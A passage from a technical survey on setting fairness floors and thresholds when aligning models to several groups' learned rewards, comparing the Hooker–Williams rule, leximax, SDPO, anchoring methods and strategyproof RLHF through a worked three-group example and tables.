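2. Maximize a second score, in which the second-lowest utility has a weight of n − 1 as long as it is within Δ of the lowest, and fix that utility too.
3. Continue upward, with the weight falling by one each time.
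4. Once the next-lowest utility is more than Δ above the lowest, choose all the remaining ones by their total.

In the example with Δ = 3, the transfer changes the utilities from 0, 2 and 5 to 0, 3 and 4. This raises the second score from 6 to 7, so the transfer now counts as an improvement.

The repair doesn't help with the jump. In the three-group example, choosing C's reward also fixes x, and with it the rewards of A and B, so the later steps can't change anything.

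### Treatments for 33 groups of patients

Chen and Hooker tested their leximax version on a budgeting problem from the original Hooker–Williams paper and compared their results with the published ones. The problem has 33 groups of patients who might receive pacemakers, hip replacements, heart valves, bypass surgery, transplants or kidney dialysis. The planner must treat all of a group or none of it. Dialysis costs a lot for each QALY it adds, but most dialysis patients are very badly off without it. Chen and Hooker warn that the cost and clinical data are out of date, so the results are not recommendations.

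| Δ in QALYs | Original rule: average QALYs | Original rule: dialysis groups treated, of 12 | Leximax version: average QALYs | Leximax version: dialysis groups treated, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.23 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.43 | 3 | 6.94 | 12 |
| 10 | 7.06 | 11 | 6.61 | 12 |
| 16 | 7.19 | 10 | 6.31 | 12 |

The original rule's allocation also changes abruptly here. When Δ goes from 5.59 to 5.60, the number of dialysis groups treated rises from 5 to 11, and all six groups awaiting double or triple bypass surgery lose their operations. Average QALYs fall only from 7.20 to 7.06. The change is abrupt partly because the rule has to treat whole groups, but a planner who chose Δ = 5.5 or 6 based on what the number means would hardly expect such different budgets.

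The leximax version moves money to dialysis much earlier, starting at a Δ of 0.3. Chen and Hooker infer that most patients are within a few months of the worst-off. But the extra attention to disadvantaged groups lowers average QALYs, which at the largest values of Δ are 16% below the maximum, compared with 5% under the original rule. At those values it funds no pacemakers, even though they are relatively cheap, because pacemaker patients are the best off without treatment.

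The average doesn't always fall as Δ increases. In the leximax version, it falls to 5.94 for Δ between 13.2 and 14.5 and then recovers. Chen and Hooker suggest discarding that range, since a higher Δ gives a result that is both fairer and more efficient.

### Neighbourhoods that no shelter can reach

Their second application is closer to the problem of an extreme group. A planner decides where to build emergency shelters and assigns each of 50 neighbourhoods to one. Utility is the negative of the distance residents have to travel. Chen and Hooker adapted two standard test problems, with 25 and 50 possible sites.

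In both, the lowest utilities soon stopped improving as Δ rose. A few neighbourhoods were far from every possible site and remained badly off even with high priority. The leximax steps then helped other disadvantaged neighbourhoods, while residents of some of the best-served ones had to travel further.

These remote neighbourhoods could not use up the whole budget, because past a certain point more spending would not help them. Group C is a harder case because its reward keeps rising slightly with every increase in x, so leximax would keep serving C and never reach the second-worst group.

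### When the rule depends on how well off everyone is

Δ stays fixed in all circumstances, but hospitals change their priorities in emergencies. They tend to treat the sickest first in normal times, but in a crisis they give priority to patients likely to survive. After Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, for example, its staff first evacuated patients who could walk and evacuated the critically ill last.

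Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, build this shift into the welfare function. In their main illustration, utilities are survival probabilities, and overall welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) · average + v · minimum.

The weight on the worst-off is v itself, so the worst-off matter more when society is doing well. Solving for v gives average/(1 + average − minimum).

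Hooker and Williams apply this rule to a shortage of ventilators. Without a ventilator, vulnerable patients survive with probability 0.1 and stronger patients with probability 0.5. A ventilator doubles either probability, so it saves more lives among the stronger patients. If there are ventilators for half of all patients, the best policy treats the vulnerable first as long as they make up less than about 19% of the population. If there are ventilators for only a fifth of patients, the limit falls to 15%. Above the limit, the stronger patients go first.

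When there are more vulnerable patients than ventilators, the stronger patients go first whatever the survival probabilities are. Some vulnerable patients will go untreated under any policy, so the minimum stays at 0.1 and favouring the vulnerable only lowers the average. The switch therefore depends on how many people need help as well as how much each gains, but the three-group example varies only how much each gains.

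In the three-group example, with rewards divided by 10 to lie between 0 and 1, this formula gives C nothing. C would get help only if its best possible reward were above about 6.7, and it would then get the full maximin solution. The formula therefore limits an extreme group's influence by giving it nothing, and its solution changes abruptly, as it does under the Hooker–Williams rule.

Echenique and colleagues also characterize the opposite attitude, in which the worst-off matter more when times are bad. They cite Indonesia, whose government directed scholarships to the poorest students in response to the 1997 financial crisis. One version, which is close to a hard floor, applies maximin until everyone has passed a level c* and then maximizes the average. With c* = 1, it favours values of x just above 0.5. With c* = 2, it is the same as maximin because the three groups can't all reach that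 level.

### Use with learned rewards

No published work appears to have trained a model on learned preference rewards with any of these rules. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, explain how a developer could add a social welfare function to a training objective or apply one to a trained model's predictions. They mention reinforcement learning as a possible use, but their worked example is mortgage lending.

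Training a language model on the Hooker–Williams objective would be awkward because the objective is nonconvex and can have several separate peaks. Hooker and Williams handle this with mixed-integer programming, using a yes-or-no variable for each group to record whether it counts at its own reward or at the lowest one. A language model learns by small steps uphill, so its starting point can determine which peak it reaches. In the three-group example with Δ = 5, the best policy is x = 0, with a score of 20. If a model starts at x = 0.5, the gap between A and C is only 4, and small steps would take it up to x = 5/6, where the score is 15.

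With few groups, a developer could avoid this by training a separate policy for each way of setting the yes-or-no variables and keeping the highest-scoring one. In the three-group example, that means comparing the total-reward policy with the maximin policy. The reversed rule doesn't need this precaution, because its score has no separate peaks when policies can be mixed.

Δ would also lose much of its meaning. A gap of three QALYs compares two patients on one scale, but each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero. Adding 3 points to C's reward for every response would lower the switching point from 7.5 to 5.25. With Δ = 6, this shift determines whether C gets nothing or 58% of the adjustment. Under the reversed rule with Δ = 7, it would reduce C's share from 25% to zero.

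## How thresholds are chosen, compared across the cases

Adding three points to all of group C's rewards does not change any predictions about C's choices, but it can change whether C gets any help under the Hooker–Williams rule. Every threshold in reward units has some version of this problem. A developer therefore has to define the reward scale so that a given number means the same thing for every group before choosing how high to set a floor.

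### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons alone are enough for some purposes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) follows Harsanyi in treating the sum of users' utilities as the goal. It aims to recover average utility only up to a positive scale, since that is enough to determine, at least approximately, which policies ordinary training can produce. Setting a floor requires more than comparisons because a floor is an absolute level.

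Comparing two groups is harder still because, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), learned rewards are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems with poems and programs with programs, the data can't show whether a poem that scores 3 is better than a program that scores 2. The same problem arises when rewards are fitted separately for groups A and C. Members of each group judge responses for themselves, and nobody judges whether a response helps A more than it helps C. A floor of 1 therefore has no common meaning for the two groups until the developer anchors both rewards to something outside the comparisons.

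### Anchoring to a baseline policy

Xiong and Singh assume a known baseline policy and a constant K, and fix each reward so that its average under the baseline is K. A group's reward is then K plus the group's gain or loss relative to the baseline. Suppose K = 0 and the baseline in the three-group example is x = 0.2, where the rewards are (8, 8, 0.4). The anchored rewards are then 2 − 10x for A and B and 2x − 0.4 for C.

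Using the same K for every group treats the baseline as equally good for all of them. Here the baseline gives A and B four fifths of their best reward and C only one fifth, but all three now score 0. Maximin keeps x at 0.2, because any change would put at least one group below 0. Whenever one group can gain only if another loses, maximin on rewards anchored this way returns the baseline, however unfair it is.

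A baseline also sets the zero of each group's scale but leaves the unit open. Suppose the developer allows each group to lose at most one point relative to the baseline. That is a small loss for A and B, but C has only 0.4 points to lose. Maximizing the total then moves x to 0, which leaves C with nothing and still satisfies the rule.

Dividing each group's reward by the difference between its best and worst possible values would set a common unit. The rewards become 1 − x for A and B and x for C, and maximin chooses x = 0.5. However, this counts C's largest possible gain as equal to A's, an ethical judgment that the data can't settle.

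### Anchoring to what people reject

Annotators can also supply the anchor themselves. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let them reject all the responses on offer. The reward of a response y is then

R(y) = ln P(choose y) − ln P(reject all).

When annotators see a response on its own, it scores 0 if they accept it half the time and 1.39 if they accept it 80% of the time. Zero therefore has the same behavioural meaning for every group, but the size of a unit still depends on how consistently each group chooses. The standard for acceptance can also change with the prompt, since people may forgive a small error in a creative text that they would reject in a factual answer.

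Some developers already collect this information but discard it. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference data set has a label for pairs in which neither response is valid, but its creators used the label only to remove those pairs. Rebalancing the data also distorts the fitted rewards. If C's annotators reject everything in half of all cases, and a developer removes enough of those cases to reduce their share to a quarter, all of C's fitted rewards rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, so C may appear to have reached a floor when it hasn't.

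### Five floors for the three-group example

The next table compares five ways of setting floors, with the example's rewards taken at face value. Each row uses the policy with the highest total reward among those that meet all the floors. The last column shows the result if C's best possible reward is 0.5 instead of 2.

| Floor | Values of x that meet it | Rewards chosen | x if C's best is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
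| 1 for every group | 0.5 to 0.9 | (5, 5, 1) | No policy meets it |
| 40% of each group's own best | 0.4 to 0.6 | (6, 6, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| Each group's reward under a reference model with x = 0.2 | 0.2 only | (8, 8, 0.4) | 0.20 |
| 90% of the maximin value | 0.75 to 0.85 | (2.5, 2.5, 1.5) | 0.86 |
| Levels the groups call acceptable: 4, 4 and 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.6 | (7.5, 7.5, 0.5) | No policy meets it |

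A common number is the simplest choice, and researchers often pick one without much argument. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits average harm to 0 "for simplicity", although its harm scores also come from comparisons. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its limit a "user-specified safety threshold", so in practice whoever runs the training chooses it. Both papers balance helpfulness against harm, not one group of people against another. For groups, a common number is very sensitive to the scale of each group's rewards. Adding 1 to C's rewards makes C meet a floor of 1 before training starts, while halving them instead makes it impossible for any policy to meet all three floors.

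If the threshold is a share of each group's own best reward, the unit of C's reward no longer matters, as with a cap set that way. But C also takes 40% of the adjustment however little it can gain, as it does with the cap. The zero point still matters unless the developer measures from each group's worst reward. In this example, the highest share that all groups can reach is 50%, since A and B like the same response. If ten groups each wanted a different response and got nothing from the others, the highest common share would be 10%.

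The developer also has to find each group's best, usually by training a policy for that group alone. Such a policy may exploit errors in the reward model. If this raised C's measured best from 2 to 3, C's 40% floor would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, and x would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

The main advantage of a floor slightly below the maximin value is that it is always feasible. But C's share is then a fixed fraction of what maximin would give it, so it still grows as C becomes harder to please. With a floor at 90% of the maximin value, C takes 75% of the adjustment instead of 83%. With a floor at half the maximin value, x = 0.42 and the rewards are (5.8, 5.8, 0.8). The developer must estimate the maximin value first and still has to choose the fraction.

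Acceptable levels come closest to the idea of having enough. A model can set them, as GPT-4 did for SITAlign's harmlessness threshold, or people can set them by rejecting responses. But nothing ensures that any policy can meet them all. If C's members accept only responses worth at least 3 to them, no policy can satisfy them, because their best possible reward is 2.

### Searching for a threshold

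A developer can also try several thresholds and keep the one that does best on validation data, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did for the Inada transformation. Xiong and Singh say that humans can provide the required level c or it can be found by tuning. In one of their tests, on harmlessness and helpfulness, c was 0.5. In another, on harmlessness and humor, it was 1.3. The policies finished 0.015 to 0.229 from the target set in the first test and 0.217 to 0.720 from the target set in the second, so none reached its target.

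A search needs a score for comparing results, and that score largely determines which threshold it selects. In the three-group example, a search scored by total reward selects the lowest floor available, while one scored by the lowest group reward selects the maximin value. A search is useful for finding the best setting when the goal is clear, but here the disagreement is about the goal.

### No group worse off than before

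A floor at the reference model's rewards is attractive because no group can complain that training harmed it. In the example, it also stops training completely, because from x = 0.2, raising x hurts A and B, and lowering x hurts C. The policy can change only in ways that help some groups and hurt none, such as by adding a new response with rewards (9, 9, 1).

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that looks for such changes. It uses only each user's ranking of sampled outputs and doesn't fit a reward model, so neither the zero nor the unit of the reward scale matters. A new policy stochastically dominates the old one for a user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. This means that, for each output in the ranking, the chance of getting something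 at least that good must not fall. The requirement is stricter than a floor on average reward. If a policy that always gave a fair answer now gives an excellent or a bad one with equal probability, a user's average reward may rise, but the new policy doesn't dominate the old one.

If every user ranks one output at least as high as another, moving probability from the second to the first preserves dominance for everyone. SDPO goes through the users in random order and moves probability to each user's favourite output from outputs that all users rank lower. It then trains the policy toward the resulting probabilities.

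Suppose the reference model in the three-group example gives A and B's favourite response 56% of the time, C's favourite 14% of the time, and a useless response that everyone ranks last the other 30%. The rewards are (5.6, 5.6, 0.28). SDPO can reassign that 30%. If the first group in the order claims all of it, A and B's favourite gains 20 percentage points and C's gains 10, averaged over the possible orders, which gives rewards of (7.6, 7.6, 0.48). SDPO can then make no further moves.

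Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that travels across a plane to a goal, using two simulated rankers in place of groups of people. Both rankers preferred short routes, but only one preferred routes that avoided certain grey areas. The initial policy imitated demonstrations of both preferences. They compared SDPO with a method trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards and with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which learned from pairwise preferences. The table gives reward gains in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. The dominance columns show how many of 100 new routes could be paired one-to-one with 100 old routes so that the ranker preferred the new one in each pair.

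| Method | Gain, ranker 1 | Gain, ranker 2 | Gain, equal mixture | Dominance, ranker 1 | Dominance, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, combined | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.549 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | 1.800 | −0.223 | 1.772 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | 0.620 | 0.438 | 1.090 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only SDPO improved results for both rankers. Its gain for the first ranker was about a third of SPO's, and its gain on the equal mixture was also well below SPO's. The method that used the true rewards had the lowest gain on the mixture, which suggests that it trained poorly, so SPO is the more informative comparison.

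These two rankers often agreed because both liked short routes. Agreement becomes rare with more users. If rankings were random and independent, two users would agree on half of all pairs of outputs, but ten would all agree on only 0.2%. The reference-model floor therefore limits an extreme group's influence by giving every group a veto. Like any margin over the reference model, it also preserves any neglect already present in that model.

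### Groups that overstate their needs

A group whose answers determine its floor has a reason to misreport them. If C's members claim to accept only responses worth 1 to them, when they would accept 0.5, their share of the adjustment rises from 25% to 50%.

Under a common floor, C instead gains by understating how strongly it prefers its favourite response. C's reward of 2 for that response means that its members choose it over the other one 88% of the time. If they choose it only 78% of the time, the fitted reward falls to about 1.25. A floor of 1 then requires x = 0.8, and C's true reward rises from 1 to 1.6. But if they choose it less than about 75% of the time, the floors become infeasible, and a ceiling on the multipliers could leave C with nothing.

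SDPO can be manipulated too, even though it uses only rankings. In the example with the useless response, C could claim to prefer that response to the one A and B like. SDPO could then move the 30% only to C's favourite, which would raise C's reward to 0.88 instead of 0.48 and leave A and B at 5.6.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF has the same weakness. In their example, response a is worth ½ to each of two annotators, while response b is worth ¾ to the first and ⅜ to the second. Maximin chooses a. If the first annotator answers as though a were worth 0, maximin chooses b, and that annotator gets ¾ instead of ½. If the policy can mix the two responses, the first annotator gains less by lying but still gets about 0.64.

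Abandoning floors and maximin wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that ordinary reward learning can also create this incentive when preferences differ between groups. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when a method maximizes average reward, a single annotator can make it perform almost arbitrarily badly by feigning a strong preference about something nobody cares about.

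Their remedy replaces the average with a median. It describes each annotator's reward by weights on known features of the responses, takes the median weight for each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. They prove that an annotator can then gain only a little from lying, and that this gain shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. The proof assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently, which rules out direct conflicts over a single response. They also prove that without an assumption of this kind, any method that removes the incentive to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average, where k is the number of annotators.

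A median is hard to manipulate because it disregards extreme reports. It does so even when those reports are honest, which severely disadvantages an extreme group. In the three-group example, A and B put weights of (10, 0) on the two responses and C puts (0, 2). The medians are (10, 0), so the policy would choose x = 0.

### Floors that groups reach only on paper

A policy can meet a floor according to the reward model while the people whose satisfaction the model estimates remain dissatisfied. Rho and Lee measured a related error in a system that writes several texts and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A small Gemma 3 model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the annotators. The number of unacceptable texts that the reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with 32 samples, even though average quality improved.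 The highest of 32 imperfect scores is more likely to be an overestimate than a single score is.

The remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. Rho and Lee set it at about 0.60 after 16 samples and 0.75 after 32, and stopped after the first 16 if one of them passed. False approvals fell to 63, and average true quality fell from 0.486 to 0.466. A stricter threshold will also reject some acceptable texts. More importantly, the calibration uses the reward model's own scores, so it can correct for scores that are high by chance but not for scores that are consistently wrong for a group. Correcting those would require members of the group to rate a sample of the trained model's responses after each round of training.

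Small groups raise the related problem of uncertain estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within its harm limit, and requires the model to do so with high probability. Chittepu and colleagues describe another method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, not just the average. Both methods concern helpfulness and harmlessness, but the first is easy to adapt to groups. A developer can require the lower end of the confidence interval for C's reward, rather than the estimate itself, to reach the floor.

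In the three-group example with a floor of 1, if the standard error of C's reward is 0.2, a one-sided 95% bound requires an estimate of 1.33 for C. Meeting it raises x from 0.5 to 0.66 and lowers A's and B's rewards from 5 to about 3.4. With a standard error above 0.49, no policy can pass the test and keep A and B at their own floors. The policy therefore has to shift further toward C when the developer has less data about C. Collecting more comparisons from C's members may be better than lowering A's and B's rewards to allow for the uncertainty.

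### When someone has to stay below

If a floor is out of reach, a developer can lower it with a penalty for doing so, as resilient constrained learning does. This doesn't settle whether the shortfalls are spread fairly across groups, which is the second test Hertweck and colleagues propose. With a floor of 2 in the three-group example, the policy with the smallest total shortfall has x = 0.8, and C bears the whole shortfall of 0.4. Spreading the shortfall equally gives each group a shortfall of 0.33, for a total of 1.0, and that policy is the maximin solution. A developer who insists on equal shortfalls therefore gives C back the influence that the floor was meant to limit.

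A system can also decline to answer. Rho and Lee suggest that a customer-service chatbot could hand the conversation to a human agent if no candidate response is acceptable. This could help C's members without taking anything from A or B, but it takes staff time and works only when the system is answering one person, not when it is writing a text that everyone reads.

### Who should set the number

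*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* calls choosing a threshold for a given reward model "not particularly challenging in practice", because GPT-4's judgments can provide a first estimate and human feedback can refine it. That is plausible for harmlessness, where the question is which responses are safe enough. But when groups conflict, the threshold also determines how much some groups give up to bring others up to it.

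C's members know best which responses are good enough for them, but a high floor disadvantages only A and B, who therefore have a reason to set it too low. The students who agreed on income floors in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments avoided this conflict because they didn't know which income they would receive, but annotators already know which group they belong to. The affected groups did not agree on a threshold in any of the reward-learning experiments described so far. Researchers chose it, or it came from a model's judgments or a parameter search.

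Different people could answer the two questions. Each group could label the responses it finds acceptable, and a panel drawn from all the groups could then decide how much of that standard to guarantee, knowing what other groups would lose. In the three-group example, the panel would learn that A and B each lose 2.5 points for every half point C gains. The panel's members would still have their own interests, but they would be debating a specific trade-off instead of an abstract number.

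### The cases side by side

In the table, "out of reach" means that no policy can meet the threshold for every group or reward at once.

| Method | What it bounds | If the threshold is out of reach | Who or what set the threshold | Tested on groups of people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Nothing; it raises the lowest reward as far as it can | No threshold to miss | Nobody | Simulated groups only |
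| Income floor in the laboratory | Lowest income | The experiments didn't test this | Students, by vote | Yes, but with incomes, not learned rewards |
| Hard floor with multipliers | Each group's average reward, from below | Approaches maximin, or gives up on the group if the ceiling is low | Researchers | No; the groups were nodes in a network |
| Relaxed floor | The price of each shortfall | Lowers the floor | Researchers, through the cost κ | No; time steps and network layers |
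| Projection optimization | Distance from a target set | Gets as close as it can | Researchers | No; reward dimensions |
| SITAlign | Average secondary rewards at each token | Exact multipliers grow without limit | GPT-4's judgments | No; reward dimensions |
| Inada transformation | The weight of each unit of reward | Keeps a constant weight on the shortfall | Search on validation data | No; reward dimensions |
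| Hooker–Williams rule | The loss it accepts to help the worst-off, through a gap Δ | No fixed level to miss; it switches to total utility when helping costs too much | A planner chooses Δ | Patient groups in a budget model, without learned rewards |
| SDPO | Each user's losses relative to the initial policy | Can't happen, but training may have no room to improve | The initial policy | No; two simulated rankers |
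| Reward with a reject option | The quality of each response | Can decline to answer | Simulated annotators | No; one simulated population |
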